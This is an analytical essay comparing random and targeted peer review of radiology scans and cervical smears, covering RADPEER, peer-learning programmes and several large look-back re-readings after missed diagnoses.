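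Skipping hard cases can't be the main reason the count is low, though it surely lowers it. In the later study by O'Keeffe and colleagues, software again chose the scans and radiologists reviewed 93 percent of them, so they had little chance to avoid hard cases. The yield was still only 0.42 percent. At MD Anderson, radiologists recorded more disagreements when they chose the scans themselves than when the scans were selected at random. Radiologists who want to meet a quota may pick easy scans, but others use the voluntary system to report errors, and at that hospital the error reporting had the stronger effect.

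#### Nobody likes marking down a colleague

More than 300 practices answered the College's 2018 survey of RADPEER participants. Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues published the results in *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*, which Radiology Business summarised. About 31 percent of respondents said that radiologists at their practice under-reported significant discrepancies, while 44 percent said they did not. Fifty-six percent worried that lawyers could obtain the scores for malpractice suits, and 38 percent worried that the scores could hurt a doctor's credentialing. About a third found it awkward to evaluate senior colleagues.

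These reports of feelings and suspicions don't show how many scores people softened, but the Edmonton pilot provides somewhat more direct evidence. Reviewers there gave a score of 2 in only 0.1 percent of cases, compared with 1.4 to 3.6 percent reported by other practices. The researchers suspected that some of the 1s should have been 2s. They cite a study at a children's hospital where reviewers had officially agreed with a report but added criticisms that would have justified a 2. The Edmonton reviewers could also give a 0 for excellent work, which they did three times. They gave the worst score, 4, once.

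RADPEER holds back every case scored 2b or higher until a committee at the practice has reviewed it, and the practice can change the score before submitting it to the College. This gives radiologists some protection against unfair scores, and a committee may well be right to overrule a single reviewer. It also gives colleagues a second chance to be lenient before the disagreement enters the national figures.

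Accreditation probably makes the problem worse. In the survey, 92 percent of practices said they used RADPEER to satisfy accreditation requirements, and a practice can meet those requirements by completing reviews, even if it finds no errors. A reviewer who gives a deserved 3 may cause trouble for a colleague who will be scoring the reviewer's own work next month. One response has been peer learning, in which radiologists discuss errors without scoring anyone.

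### Twenty-one raters and twenty-five scans

Even reviewers who want to be strict may disagree about what deserves a bad score. For *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), Bender, Linnau and colleagues took 25 cases from their department's database of discrepancies and removed the names and original reports. They gave 21 specialist radiologists the images, the reason for each scan and a description of the disagreement, and each radiologist scored all the cases on the RADPEER scale.

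The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' kappa was 0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two raters would agree on 40 percent of cases by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.11 means that they agree on about 47 percent. When the researchers asked only whether a case scored at least 3, the level that would trigger further review, kappa rose to 0.20. In 20 of the 25 cases, the raters disagreed about whether there had been any discrepancy.

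This was a hard test because somebody had already disputed every case. Radiologists agree much better on ordinary scans. In the Montreal study, kappa was 0.86 for whether a head CT showed anything clinically relevant. But a scoring system matters most in disputed cases, and in those cases the score depended heavily on who gave it. The Edmonton committee upheld all of its reviewers' 3s and 4s as errors, but its members knew that a colleague had already called them errors.

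Disagreement of this kind doesn't necessarily lower the yield, because some raters will be too harsh and others too mild. But it does make leniency easier, because if specialists can't agree on whether a report deserves a 1 or a 3, a reviewer who wants to avoid a quarrel can give it a 1 in good conscience.

Low reviewer sensitivity also makes the scores a poor basis for judging a radiologist. Pyatt said that everyone misses significant findings in 1 to 4 percent of cases, and that a doctor who misses 10 percent has a problem. If reviewers catch 12 percent of errors, that doctor's error rate under RADPEER would be about 1.2 percent, which is normal by Pyatt's standard. Gill described the same problem in cytology, where a weak second reader makes the first look good.

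Comparing the doctor with others in RADPEER would be fairer, since 1.2 percent is about three times the Edmonton rate, but reviewers differ too much for the comparison to be reliable. Within one institution in the College's early trial, individual radiologists' rates of score 2 ranged from 0 to 7.3 percent. A radiologist whose work happens to go to the strictest reviewer could easily look worse than a less careful colleague.

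### What RADPEER had going for it

RADPEER cost around $100 per physician a year. Physicians averaged three to four reviews a day, so over 220 working days the fee comes to about 13 cents a review. At MD Anderson, a radiologist who agreed with the earlier report could record that with one click. If a review adds a minute of work on average, finding one score of 3 or 4 takes about four hours at the rate in the larger O'Keeffe study. Random rescreening of Pap smears takes roughly 60 hours per miss, although the errors are of different kinds.

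More thorough methods take much more time. Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate from Norway that giving a third of all scans a second reading took 20 to 25 percent of radiologists' working hours. They suggested reserving systematic double reading for high-risk types of examination. A department that can't spare that much time might reasonably prefer a weak check to no check at all.

The College's database also let a practice compare its results for a type of scan, such as MRI, with those of other sites across the country. Such comparisons are unreliable if practices score and correct their cases differently, but they would be impossible without a common scale. Hospitals also had a record to show accreditors that somebody was looking at every radiologist's work, which was good evidence that reviews took place but much weaker evidence that the work was accurate.

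In the larger O'Keeffe study, 94 percent of radiologists thought peer review worthwhile and 90 percent thought their scores appropriate. More than 99 percent of the scores were favourable, which makes this approval less impressive. In the pilot, 26 percent said a review had prompted them to read up on a subject or take a course. The pilot paper acknowledged that researchers still had to find out whether any of this improved later work.

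Defenders also argued that a review can catch an error in time to help the patient. Pyatt's committee agreed that finding last week's miss is more useful than finding one from two years ago, and he leaned towards reviewing only scans from the last couple of months. MD Anderson reviewed scans up to 18 months old. At Hershey, staff corrected significant errors and told patients where necessary.

RADPEER probably deserves only part of the credit for such corrections. The reviewer is already comparing the old scan with a new one from the same patient. If she notices a tumour that her colleague missed, she will describe it in the new report whether or not she scores the old report. The colleague may learn something from the score, but the patient benefits mainly from the comparison, which good radiologists made long before 2002.

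## Both professions turn to chosen cases, 2008 to 2026

Surgical pathologists make diagnoses from tissue, such as biopsies and organs removed in surgery. The federal ten percent rule doesn't cover this work, but according to Lind and colleagues in *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995), quality assurance in the field had also concentrated on retrospective audits of randomly selected cases.

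Since then, pathologists and radiologists have both turned towards reviewing cases chosen for a reason. Pathologists tend to pick kinds of specimen that they expect to be difficult, before anyone knows whether the diagnosis is wrong, while radiologists mostly collect errors that someone has already noticed.

### Difficult tissue against a random sample

Raab, Grzybicki and colleagues (2008) tried both random and focused review at one institution. For five years, pathologists re-read a random sample of all surgical cases. For the focused review, they then spent a year re-reading consecutive cases from five subspecialties where diagnosis is difficult. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government agency, summarised the study in *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*. The exact counts come from slides on a professional guideline, the College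 of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015).

| | Random review | Focused review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 7,444 | 380 |
| Any error | 195 (2.6%) | 50 (13.2%) |
| Major errors | 27 (0.36%) | 12 (3.2%) |
| Cases reviewed per major error | 276 | 32 |

A major error was one likely to affect treatment, such as calling a cancer benign. The names of the two methods can be misleading. Raab's group used "targeted random review" to mean random sampling of the whole caseload, and "focused" review to mean choosing cases by type.

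Focused review found about nine times as many major errors per case as random review. Because focused review found only 12 major errors, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 17, but even a ratio of 4 would save a department a great deal of work.

Choosing difficult tissue probably doesn't explain the whole difference. According to the Agency, the 380 cases were 0.7 percent of the cases in the five subspecialties, so those subspecialties had about 54,000 cases. The random sample was 3.5 percent of all surgical cases, which numbered about 213,000 over five years. The five subspecialties therefore made up about a quarter of the work, or more if their 54,000 cases accumulated in less than five years. If 3.2 percent of that quarter contained major errors, the random sample should have turned up about 60 from those subspecialties alone, but it turned up 27 in total. Chance may account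 for some of the gap, but the focused reviewers probably also recognised more of the errors they saw, perhaps because they knew the material was difficult.

Choosing which subspecialties to check was also hard. The major error rate was 6 percent in the worst of the five and zero in two others. If the cases were split evenly, each subspecialty had only 76, so a rate of zero doesn't prove that the department could safely stop checking those two.

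The Agency's figures don't establish how much harm the errors did. Among the random cases, 11 patients were harmed, two of them moderately. Among the focused cases, the Agency counts 18 patients harmed by major errors, which is impossible if there were only 12 such errors.

Renshaw, the first author of the AutoPap paper, had looked at the same problem with Gould in 2006. They started from the reports their institution had amended. Pathologists there had amended 4.4 percent of breast reports and 4 percent of endocrine ones, but only 1.3 percent of cytology reports. Renshaw and Gould then worked out how many of the amended reports different selection rules would have covered:

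- Reviewing every case with a nondiagnostic, "atypical" or "suspicious" result would have meant re-reading 4 percent of cases and would have covered 14 percent of the amended reports.
- Reviewing all breast, gynecologic and endocrine specimens, plus cytology from outside the cervix, would have meant re-reading 26.9 percent of cases and would have covered 88 percent.

Either rule is more than three times as productive as a random sample of the same size. The 88 percent is probably optimistic, though, because Renshaw and Gould chose the categories after seeing which ones had the most amended reports. A rule fitted to one set of cases usually does worse on the next. Amended reports also include only errors that somebody found.

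A later study by Layfield and colleagues (2017) better supports using both methods. They compared four reasons for re-reading a case at one institution (described in Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, 2026).

| Reason for the review | Cases | Errors found | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10 percent sample | 2,147 | 17 | 0.8% |
| A doctor or pathologist asked for it | 70 | 5 | 7.1% |
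| Another hospital was treating the patient | 190 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Skin specimen | 59 | 5 | 8.5% |

A requested review was nine times as likely as a random one to find an error, about the same advantage that Raab's group found for major errors. But the random sample produced 17 of the 30 errors. Doctors presumably had no reason to doubt most of those 17 cases, so without random review they would have gone uncorrected. Layfield's group recommended keeping the 10 percent random sample and adding focused reviews. That is sensible if the department has time for both, but random reviews made up 87 percent of the cases reviewed.

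Specialists who re-read difficult material may be wrong themselves, so their disagreement alone doesn't prove that the original diagnosis was an error. Kuijpers and colleagues (2015) checked specialists' accuracy on cytology specimens from chosen categories, such as fluid from around the lungs, thyroid samples and urine. Specialists re-read 218 specimens without knowing the original diagnosis and had major disagreements with it in 12.8 percent of them. Where later tissue samples could settle a disagreement, they supported the specialist 95.5 percent of the time.

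### The pathologists' guideline

In May 2015 the College of American Pathologists and an association of pathology directors published a guideline on reducing diagnostic errors. The panel members asked whether targeted review lowers the error rate, or finds more errors, compared with random review, the usual procedure or no review. They also asked which ways of choosing cases work best. They screened 823 articles published between 1992 and 2012 and extracted data from 137.

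In the 78 studies that reported major disagreements between pathologists, the median rate was 5.9 percent. It was 1.2 percent when the second reader worked at the same institution and 7.4 percent when the case came from elsewhere. Outside readers may be stricter, as they seem to be in radiology, but patients referred between hospitals also tend to have more complicated diseases. The medians are rough because the studies used 81 different definitions of a major or significant disagreement, according to *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*.

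Very few of these studies compared ways of choosing cases. Raouf Nakhleh, who co-chaired the panel, told Paxton (2015) that only five studies compared types of review, and those compared reviewing before a report went out with reviewing afterwards. Paxton mentions one study in which reviewing a particular organ system was more efficient than reviewing random cases. Nakhleh doubted that better trials were possible, since a pathologist who finds an error will always correct it. But a department could still test selection methods by assigning second readings at random to chosen or unselected cases and correcting every error it found in either group.

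The College recommended that pathologists develop procedures for reviewing cases and review them in time to help the patient, but it rated the evidence for both recommendations as low. Based on expert opinion, it also advised them to document procedures that suit the practice, monitor the results, and act where pathologists often disagree.

None of the five statements recommends targeted review over random review. In its answers to common questions, the College of American Pathologists said there was evidence that targeted review finds important errors more efficiently. It declined to specify a type or percentage of cases that every department should review, because the evidence was inconsistent and departments differ.

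One popular rule is to re-read every case diagnosed as cancer. Nakhleh warned against relying on it because up to 70 percent of interpretive errors are lesions the first pathologist missed, and a department that re-reads only positive cases will never find them. His own department at Mayo Clinic Florida had two pathologists look at every initial breast biopsy, whatever the result. Selecting cases by organ in this way includes the negative cases that selecting by diagnosis can easily omit.

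The guideline panel shared Gill's concern about poor reviewers. It warned in its slides that a group finding a disagreement in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases may have an insensitive review, and that nobody should use such results to compare laboratories without first measuring how sensitive the reviews are.

The evidence on timing was a little better. At one institution, pathologists amended 0.6 percent of reports when they reviewed cases before release, compared with 1.3 percent when they reviewed them afterwards. Part of the difference arises because an error corrected before release needs no amended report, but patients also need errors corrected early. Random audits of old cases are a poor way to do that, however accurately they measure error.

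### The 2026 update

The College of American Pathologists updated the guideline in May 2026, with Raab as co-chair of the panel. Its teaching slides, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), list two strong recommendations: pathologists should have procedures for reviewing cases, and they should review cases in time to benefit the patient. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for both as moderate. Four "good practice statements" repeat the rest of the 2015 advice and add that pathologists who often disagree about grading should use established criteria, often with fewer grades.

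The moderate rating applies to having a timely review procedure. The panel again made no recommendation between targeted and random review, although its first question included that comparison. Moderate certainty, as Dintzis and colleagues define it, means that further research may change the estimate.

The main recommendation drew on 52 studies, most of them retrospective. Many of the studies listed under targeted review had no random sample for comparison. In one, specialists re-read 1,970 breast cancer cases from other hospitals and found significant discrepancies with the original reports in 11.5 percent. The study did not measure how many errors the same specialists would have found in ordinary cases with the same amount of work.

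The panel also asked whether AI reduces errors compared with standard practice, but none of its six statements mentions AI. A blog post, *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026), describes the article behind the update as cautiously positive about AI. According to the post, AI may help find missed lesions, grade disease and choose cases for review, but it still needs validation and a regulatory framework.

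Suzanne Dintzis, who chaired the panel with Raab, said in PATH News Network's *CAP Updates Guidance on Reducing Diagnostic Errors* (2026) that pathologists needed to move from individual responsibility towards "continuous calibration and collaboration". Radiologists had been making much the same argument for years.

### One hundred and ninety submitted errors

Itri and colleagues (2018) studied an abdominal imaging department with ten radiologists. They compared a year of random RADPEER-style reviews with a year in which radiologists submitted errors they had come across and discussed them at a regular conference. The figures below are from Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*.

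| | Random review | Submitted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | nearly 1,700 | 190 |
| Minor discrepancies | 44 | 60 |
| Significant discrepancies | 0 | 94 |
| Major discrepancies | 0 | 36 |

The department found 130 significant or major errors through submissions and none through a year of random review. For a department that wants teaching material, submissions are clearly the better source. Itri's group also argued that a collection of errors can reveal patterns, and that submissions include the complicated CT and MRI scans that random reviewers often skip.

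But the table doesn't compare how well the two methods detect errors. Radiologists submitted cases because they had found a discrepancy, so every submitted case contained one. The 190 cases came from all the scans they happened to see that year, and nobody counted the scans in which they found no mistake. If the department read 50,000 scans that year, the 130 serious errors would be 0.26 percent of them, which is lower than the share of random reviews that got a score of 3 or 4 in the larger Edmonton study.

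A fair test would have the same radiologists spend equal time re-reading random scans and scans chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as every MRI of the pancreas. Raab's study came closer to this, because the pathologists chose the specimens before knowing whether they contained errors.

The zero in the random column is also suspicious. At the rate in MD Anderson's random reviews, 1,700 cases should have produced about six scores of 3 or 4, and a department would get none by chance only about one time in 400. At the 3.5 percent error rate that the panel of academic radiologists found in other practices, the same cases would have contained about 60 errors. Colleagues of the abdominal radiologists submitted 130 significant errors in a year, so it is more likely that the random reviewers overlooked serious errors or didn't want to record them than that the abdominal radiologists were unusually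 good or used a stricter definition of "significant".

Itri's results are strong evidence against the way this department did random review, but much weaker evidence against random sampling in general, because a blinded reader might have found many errors in the same 1,700 scans.

### How peer learning collects cases

The conference in Itri's study was an example of peer learning. Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, explain how it worked at their four institutions. They had found that random audits rarely turned up serious errors, especially the instructive ones. Such errors usually came to light in other ways:

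- A referring doctor discusses a scan with a radiologist and questions the report.
- A radiologist reading a new scan looks back at an earlier one and sees something her colleague missed.
- Surgery or a biopsy contradicts the report.
- Specialists disagree with the report when they discuss the patient at a conference.
- Someone makes a complaint or files an incident report.

A radiologist who learns of an error submits the case, and the person who wrote the original report gets confidential feedback. A programme leader or committee checks the submissions for errors that recur or could do serious harm, and presents the most useful ones without names. If a fault in the department's procedures caused an error, someone takes responsibility for fixing it. Larson told Orenstein, in *Peerless Review*, that his conferences in Cincinnati covered up to 30 cases an hour, because a missed fracture needs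 little discussion.

Peer learning drops the RADPEER score. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to abandon numerical scoring because it made people defensive and they spent meetings arguing about the number. They suggested sorting cases into "learning opportunities" and "great calls", in which a radiologist got something right that another might well have missed. Some of them also recorded whether the problem lay in seeing the abnormality, interpreting it, communicating it or something else, which is more useful than a score for preventing errors.

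They disagreed about whether to drop random review too. Some of their institutions had abandoned it or were considering doing so, because it took much more time and found less. Others thought it caught faults that would otherwise go unreported, such as inappropriate advice about follow-up or a badly structured report. A referring doctor may follow poor advice without suspecting that it was wrong.

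Under RADPEER at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, a computer gave each radiologist two random cases a day, which they could skip. Jennifer Broder, who ran quality and safety for the department, told Orenstein that many skipped cases that were hard or contained a mistake. Ninety-nine percent of the scores were 1s. Radiologists worried about who would see the other scores, even though the department wasn't using them for anything.

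In ten months under RADPEER, the department recorded 64 discrepancies. In ten months after the change, it recorded 488 discrepancies and 396 great calls, and it showed 286 cases at conferences, up from 47. The department is very unlikely to have started making nearly eight times as many errors, so most of the increase must come from errors that radiologists had previously not noticed or not reported.

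When Orenstein wrote, certification and regulatory bodies had not officially recognised peer learning, although Donnelly said that Joint Commission reviewers had liked his department's programme. Larson thought some of these bodies hesitated because peer learning doesn't produce the numbers that administrators want. The American College of Radiology has since accepted peer learning as an alternative to scored review for its own accreditation, which removes one of the main reasons for using RADPEER.

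### Errors without a denominator

The main objection to peer learning is that it can't show how often radiologists make mistakes. The number of submissions depends on three things:

errors submitted = errors made × share that someone notices × share of those that radiologists submit

A department knows only how many errors its radiologists report. In the hypothetical example below, radiologists make a fifth fewer errors after two years but become more willing to report them.

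| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| Share that someone notices | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those submitted | 20% | 50% |
| Errors submitted | 70 | 140 |

The number of submissions can double while a department improves, and it could fall while the department gets worse if a new manager frightened people into silence. Donnelly and colleagues report that submissions rose over time in all of their programmes, which they take as a sign of growing trust. They are probably right, but submissions would also rise if the radiologists were getting worse.

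Submissions also give a distorted picture of individual radiologists. A radiologist whose name comes up often may read more scans than her colleagues, or harder ones. Her patients may also be more likely to return to the same hospital, where somebody will compare the old scan with a new one. If a patient goes elsewhere, the first hospital is less likely to learn of the error. The same problem affects the choice of conference topics, because a department will hear most about errors that later tests expose.

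Donnelly and colleagues reply that the error rates from scored review never had much value, because scores were subjective and hard to reproduce, radiologists under-reported errors, and the resulting numbers gave a false impression of accuracy. The RADPEER results support them. If reviewers record only about an eighth of the errors in the cases they review, a department loses little by giving up the resulting error rate. But the flaws in these rates are a reason to measure errors better, since departments still need to know whether their performance, or a radiologist's, is getting worse.

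Donnelly's group also argues that the same programme can't be used both to coach people and to judge them. A radiologist who expects an error to count against a colleague will be slower to submit it, and the department will learn less. This is plausible, since people at Lahey were anxious even about scores that had no consequences. The group therefore wanted to keep peer learning completely separate from any search for poor performers.

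Hospitals still need a way to find poor performers. The Joint Commission requires them to keep collecting data on every doctor and to investigate when someone's work raises concern. Donnelly and colleagues suggested that the routine data measure participation, such as the share of peer learning conferences that a radiologist attends. This protects the programme but doesn't measure accuracy, because a careless radiologist can attend every conference. Their triggers for an investigation include complaints, worried colleagues and an excessive number of misses. All of these depend on someone noticing a problem, so a radiologist whose errors stay hidden may never be investigated.

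They did see a use for sampling in short campaigns, in which a department audits one area of practice by objective criteria, works on the weak points and then stops. The department could later repeat the audit with the same criteria to find out whether the radiologists had improved, which it can't learn from submitted cases alone.

A department could also measure its overall error rate with a small blinded sample, using the method of the Montreal head CT study, with a third reader to settle disagreements. If the true error rate is about 3.5 percent, roughly 1,300 scans would measure it to within one percentage point. Some practices reviewed 5 percent of their scans under RADPEER, which would be 5,000 a year for a department that reads 100,000. The blinded sample would be much smaller but would take longer to review. At ten minutes a scan, the second readings alone would take about 220 hours,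 compared with about 80 hours for 5,000 RADPEER reviews at one minute each.

The department could use the same sample to estimate how many errors peer learning misses. The sample should contain about 45 errors, and the department could look up how many of those errors its radiologists had already submitted. If they had submitted two, peer learning would be catching only about 4 percent of errors. The estimate would be rough, but the department would know that its conferences were discussing only a small share of the errors.

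A sample of that size is too small to judge individuals, since 20 radiologists would average only two or three errors each. A department with doubts about one radiologist has to re-read much more of that person's work.

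## When one reader's past work was re-read

Hospitals and health authorities have sometimes re-read almost everything one person or laboratory had reported, usually after something had gone badly wrong. These look-backs test the claim that routine checks at least expose a persistently weak reader, even if they catch few individual misses. Gisborne, in New Zealand, had no routine check that could have exposed such a reader, so its look-back is evidence about sampling. In Northern Ireland, routine checks did flag weak readers year after year, but managers left them at work, so that case is mostly evidence about what managers do with the results.

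### A pathologist with no second reader

Michael Bottrill read Pap smears at a community laboratory in Gisborne until he retired in March 1996. He worked alone and nobody checked that his work was competent, according to the NZ Herald's account of the official inquiry. New Zealand's Health Funding Authority had his old slides re-read after an interim High Court decision in a lawsuit in March 1999, according to the National Screening Unit's *Cervical Screening Inquiry*. Mold and Barber reported that a witness for the Authority conceded it would probably not have heard of the problem without the court case.

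MacBrayne reported that a Sydney laboratory re-read 22,976 smears from 12,099 women and judged 18 percent of them abnormal. It found high-grade abnormalities or cancer in 616 women, of whom Bottrill had identified 97. According to the Women's Health Council's *The Gisborne Inquiry*, his laboratory had not reported a high-grade result for any of the other 519. The inquiry panel concluded in 2001 that the laboratory had under-reported abnormalities to an unacceptable degree. It also blamed the Ministry of Health, which had never evaluated its national screening programme. The panel thought an evaluation would have revealed the problem.

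A small random sample would probably have revealed the problem too. If the Sydney readings were right, about 4.3 percent of the women had a high-grade abnormality that Bottrill's laboratory had not reported as one. A random sample of 100 women would have included about four of them, and would have included none only about 1 percent of the time. A sample of the same size from an ordinary laboratory would be unlikely to include even one such woman. But someone other than Bottrill would have had to re-read the slides, and the American ten percent rule would not have required that, because it exempts pathologists who work alone.

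According to the Women's Health Council's *Reporting on and Analysis of the Gisborne Cervical Screening Inquiry* (2001), Euphemia McGoogan, a Scottish pathologist brought over by Bottrill's lawyer, told the inquiry that the Sydney figures could not by themselves establish an unacceptable level of under-reporting. One of her reasons was that re-reading slides in such circumstances is biased. Her caution was reasonable, because the Polish experts described earlier put 12.3 percent of ordinary "normal" slides in the high-grade group, whereas the Sydney laboratory put only 5 percent of Bottrill's patients there. A strict enough reader can find high-grade changes in many slides that others call normal. But the panel did not rely on one number; Duffy, Barrett and Duggan's *Gisborne Cervical Smear Inquiry Report* weighed three indicators of under-reporting as well as other evidence.

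### Re-reading everything in Newport and Kerry

In 1993, a federal survey found substantial deficiencies in a hospital's cytology laboratory in Newport, Rhode Island. The hospital voluntarily closed the laboratory for a time and had almost 30,000 smears re-read. The laboratory had been right in 99.4 percent of cases. The CDC cites this as an example of why re-reading all of a laboratory's slides is rarely productive.

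That leaves about 180 wrong reports. At five minutes a slide, the re-reading would have taken 2,500 hours, or about 14 hours per wrong report. Because most smears are normal, a laboratory can get 99.4 percent of its reports right and still miss many of the abnormal smears. If this laboratory had called 2 percent of its slides positive, as in CDC's own example, and all 180 errors were misses, its false negative rate (FNR) was about 23 percent. That is slightly above the level at which CDC recommends further investigation.

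The hospital could have learned nearly as much about the laboratory by re-reading a random tenth of the slides. A sample of 3,000 would have given an error rate of 0.6 percent, plus or minus 0.3 points. Re-reading the other 27,000 would mainly have served the 160 or so women whose reports were wrong.

In radiology, University Hospital Kerry in Ireland arranged a similar review after missed cancers came to light in 2017. It covered more than 46,000 scans and X-rays that one locum radiologist had reported. By the end of 2018, it had identified 11 patients whose cancer diagnosis had been delayed. Even at two minutes an image, the review would have taken more than 1,500 hours, or about 140 hours for each of those patients.

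Random review would have been unlikely to find those 11 patients. A 5 percent sample would have included about 2,300 of the images. Assuming one misread image per patient, even a perfect reviewer would have had less than an even chance of finding any of the 11 delayed cancers. The review might still have raised concern about the radiologist if he had also made many lesser errors.

### Years of warnings in Northern Ireland

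The laboratory of the Southern Health and Social Care Trust, a public body that runs health services in part of Northern Ireland, read about 25,000 smears a year and checked far more than a tenth of them. British laboratories normally give every negative slide a quick second look, and this one also introduced full second readings. It used these checks to calculate each first reader's sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides that the person caught. The national standards were 90 percent for all abnormalities and 95 percent for high-grade ones.

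The laboratory's figure for all abnormalities was between 84 and 89 percent for six years from 2014, according to the Southern Trust's *Summary Learning Report* (2025). Two readers were well below 90 percent for seven years. Chance is a poor explanation, because a reader whose true rate was exactly 90 percent would fall below it in about half of all years, but would do so seven years in a row only about one time in 128.

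The Public Health Agency, which commissioned the screening and inspected the laboratories, noticed some of this. NHS England's *Independent Review of the Quality Assurance Arrangements for Cervical Screening* (2025) traces what happened to its concerns:

- In 2009 inspectors noted that the way the laboratory did its second looks might be affecting its figures, but they also recorded that its monitoring was robust.
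- In 2014 they raised the extra readings and the monitoring of staff, then wrote that there were no significant issues of concern.
- In 2015 they questioned some readers' sensitivity at a data review. The record of the meeting states that all staff met national standards.
- In 2019 they recommended that the trust consider taking one reader off screening. The trust replied that the reader's performance was satisfactory.

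That reader carried on until October 2021. The trust's review panel later found that its assurance had been incorrect. New clinical leaders at the laboratory finally took the problem to senior management in 2021 and 2022.

Several things made it easy not to act. The laboratory was short of staff, partly because everyone expected HPV testing to replace the smear and few people wanted to train for a disappearing job. The two weak readers worked a lot of overtime and read up to three times as many slides as their colleagues, so removing them would have created a large backlog. The laboratory had also set its own "action levels" below the national standards. At the Agency, posts were empty or temporarily filled for much of 2015 to 2023. Four of the five final inspection reports that NHS England examined came out between 6 and 15 months after the visit, although the target was 12 weeks.

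People also had a legitimate reason to doubt the figures. Gill warned that a poor second reader makes the first look good. Suppose a first reader catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides. If a quick second look finds 3 of the 20 she missed, her calculated sensitivity is 80/83, or 96 percent. If a full second reading finds 10 of them, it is 80/90, or 89 percent, and she fails the standard even though she read the slides the same way.

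Atherton (2026), in *Summary Report on Issues Related to Northern Ireland Cervical Screening Programme (NICSP)*, reviewed all the investigations for the health minister and found that laboratories and official guidance still disagreed about how to calculate sensitivity. He judged the trust's data flawed and thought no one could say whether the flaws explained all of the apparent underperformance. The trust's panel thought the flaws did not excuse it. The panel has the better argument about the two weakest readers, because a method applied to everyone doesn't easily explain why those two lowered the laboratory's average. But the panel could not establish how many slides had received a full second reading, so even this comparison may not be entirely fair.

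The trust may not have been unusual. UTV (2024) reported on another laboratory in Northern Ireland where one reader fell short of both standards for six years in a row. In one twelve-month period, nine of its fifteen readers fell short of at least one. When most readers fail, the standard or the data may be at fault, which is a reason to investigate sooner.

### Seventeen thousand women

Consultants from the Royal College of Pathologists reported in 2023 that a significant number of women had probably received negative results on smears that other laboratories would have called abnormal. They did not recommend a look-back, partly because they doubted that laboratories had the capacity. The trust and the Agency went ahead with one after HPV testing freed readers at Northern Ireland's other laboratories. The look-back covered 17,425 women whose last smear between 2008 and 2021 had first been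 read by one of four underperforming readers.

The result did not change for 96 percent of the 15,566 women whose slides could be re-read. The trust invited 64 women for further examination, and 11 needed treatment for precancerous changes or other significant findings, according to the Southern Trust's *Cervical Cytology Review* (2024). None had cancer. At six to eight minutes a slide, reading each one once would have taken between 1,600 and 2,100 hours, or at least 140 hours for each woman who needed treatment.

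*Independent expert opinion on findings of the Cervical Screening Review* (Wilson and Brown, 2025) puts the number of high-grade misses at six. Wilson, who assessed the slide review, inferred from this that the original readings had a high-grade sensitivity of 99.96 percent. He put their low-grade sensitivity at 97.7 percent and judged both figures high compared with the national standards.

But these percentages are the share of negative reports that re-reading confirmed, not sensitivity. Someone who called every slide negative without looking would score about 99 percent for high-grade changes, because only about one slide in a hundred shows them. The table instead gives an estimated FNR, assuming that the four readers' slides were abnormal as often as the laboratory's slides in general, about 7 percent overall and 1 percent high-grade.

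| | High-grade | All abnormalities |
|---|---|---|
| Misses found on re-reading | 6 | about 350 |
| Negative reports upheld | 99.96% | 97.7% |
| Abnormal slides caught originally, estimated | about 170 | about 1,170 |
| Estimated FNR | 3 to 4% | 23% |

On this estimate, the laboratory caught about 96 percent of high-grade slides, which meets the standard, and 77 percent of all abnormal slides, which doesn't. The estimate is rough because the laboratory's high-grade rate changed a good deal over the years and the look-back covered only each woman's last smear. Still, 77 percent is close to the 80 percent or so that large blinded studies found elsewhere, and nearly all the misses were mild changes that often disappear. So Atherton was probably right that the look-back makes widespread harm unlikely, though Wilson's percentages are not good evidence for this. Many of the slides may have had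 two full readings before the laboratory reported them, so the first readers probably caught a smaller share of abnormal slides than the laboratory did overall.

The look-back found no cancers partly because it excluded women who already had a cancer diagnosis. Twelve of those women would otherwise have qualified, and a separate audit raised concerns about the original reading for 8 of them.

### Reading a slide when you know what happened next

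The trust's panel examined a different, probably overlapping group of twelve women, who were diagnosed with cervical cancer between 2018 and 2024. First readers had called 19 of their 29 earlier slides negative, and reviewers found abnormal cells on 14 of those 19 (74 percent). The panel took these cases because an audit had already judged them unsatisfactory, so the 74 percent isn't an error rate for the laboratory.

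The reviewers also knew that each woman had developed cancer. A few cells on a normal smear often look slightly odd, and a first reader passes most of these cells, usually correctly. Because of hindsight bias, a reviewer who knows about the cancer will search longer and is more inclined to call the same cells abnormal. Even with that knowledge, the reviewers disagreed with one another about 5 of the 29 slides.

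One way to measure the effect is to mix the cancer patients' slides with ordinary ones and not tell reviewers which is which, as the Polish team did. Its experts called 23.9 percent of the ordinary "normal" slides abnormal. If they recognised every real abnormality but also called that share of truly normal slides abnormal, only about 40 percent of the cancer patients' slides would have to be abnormal to produce the 54.6 percent that the experts reported. This probably corrects too much, because some of the ordinary slides must have had real abnormalities that were missed the first time. But without the ordinary slides, a reader of the study would have had no reason to correct the figure.

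Mixing does not remove the bias from knowing why the slides are being re-read. Readers in Northern Ireland knew about the scandal, and Wilson expected this to make them report too many abnormalities, which makes the finding of six high-grade misses more reassuring. His comparison of the look-back with published studies that had found more misses was weaker. One was an American study of 3,762 earlier smears, with false negative rates of 10.1 or 19.7 percent, depending on the definition. All those smears came from women who had since received a high-grade or cancer diagnosis, whereas the look-back had excluded women with cancer.

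Re-reading only slides that were first read by weak readers can miss errors made by the senior colleagues who checked other readers' work. The twelve women's slides included three that the first reader had called abnormal and a more senior colleague had changed to negative. Two of those colleagues were consultants.

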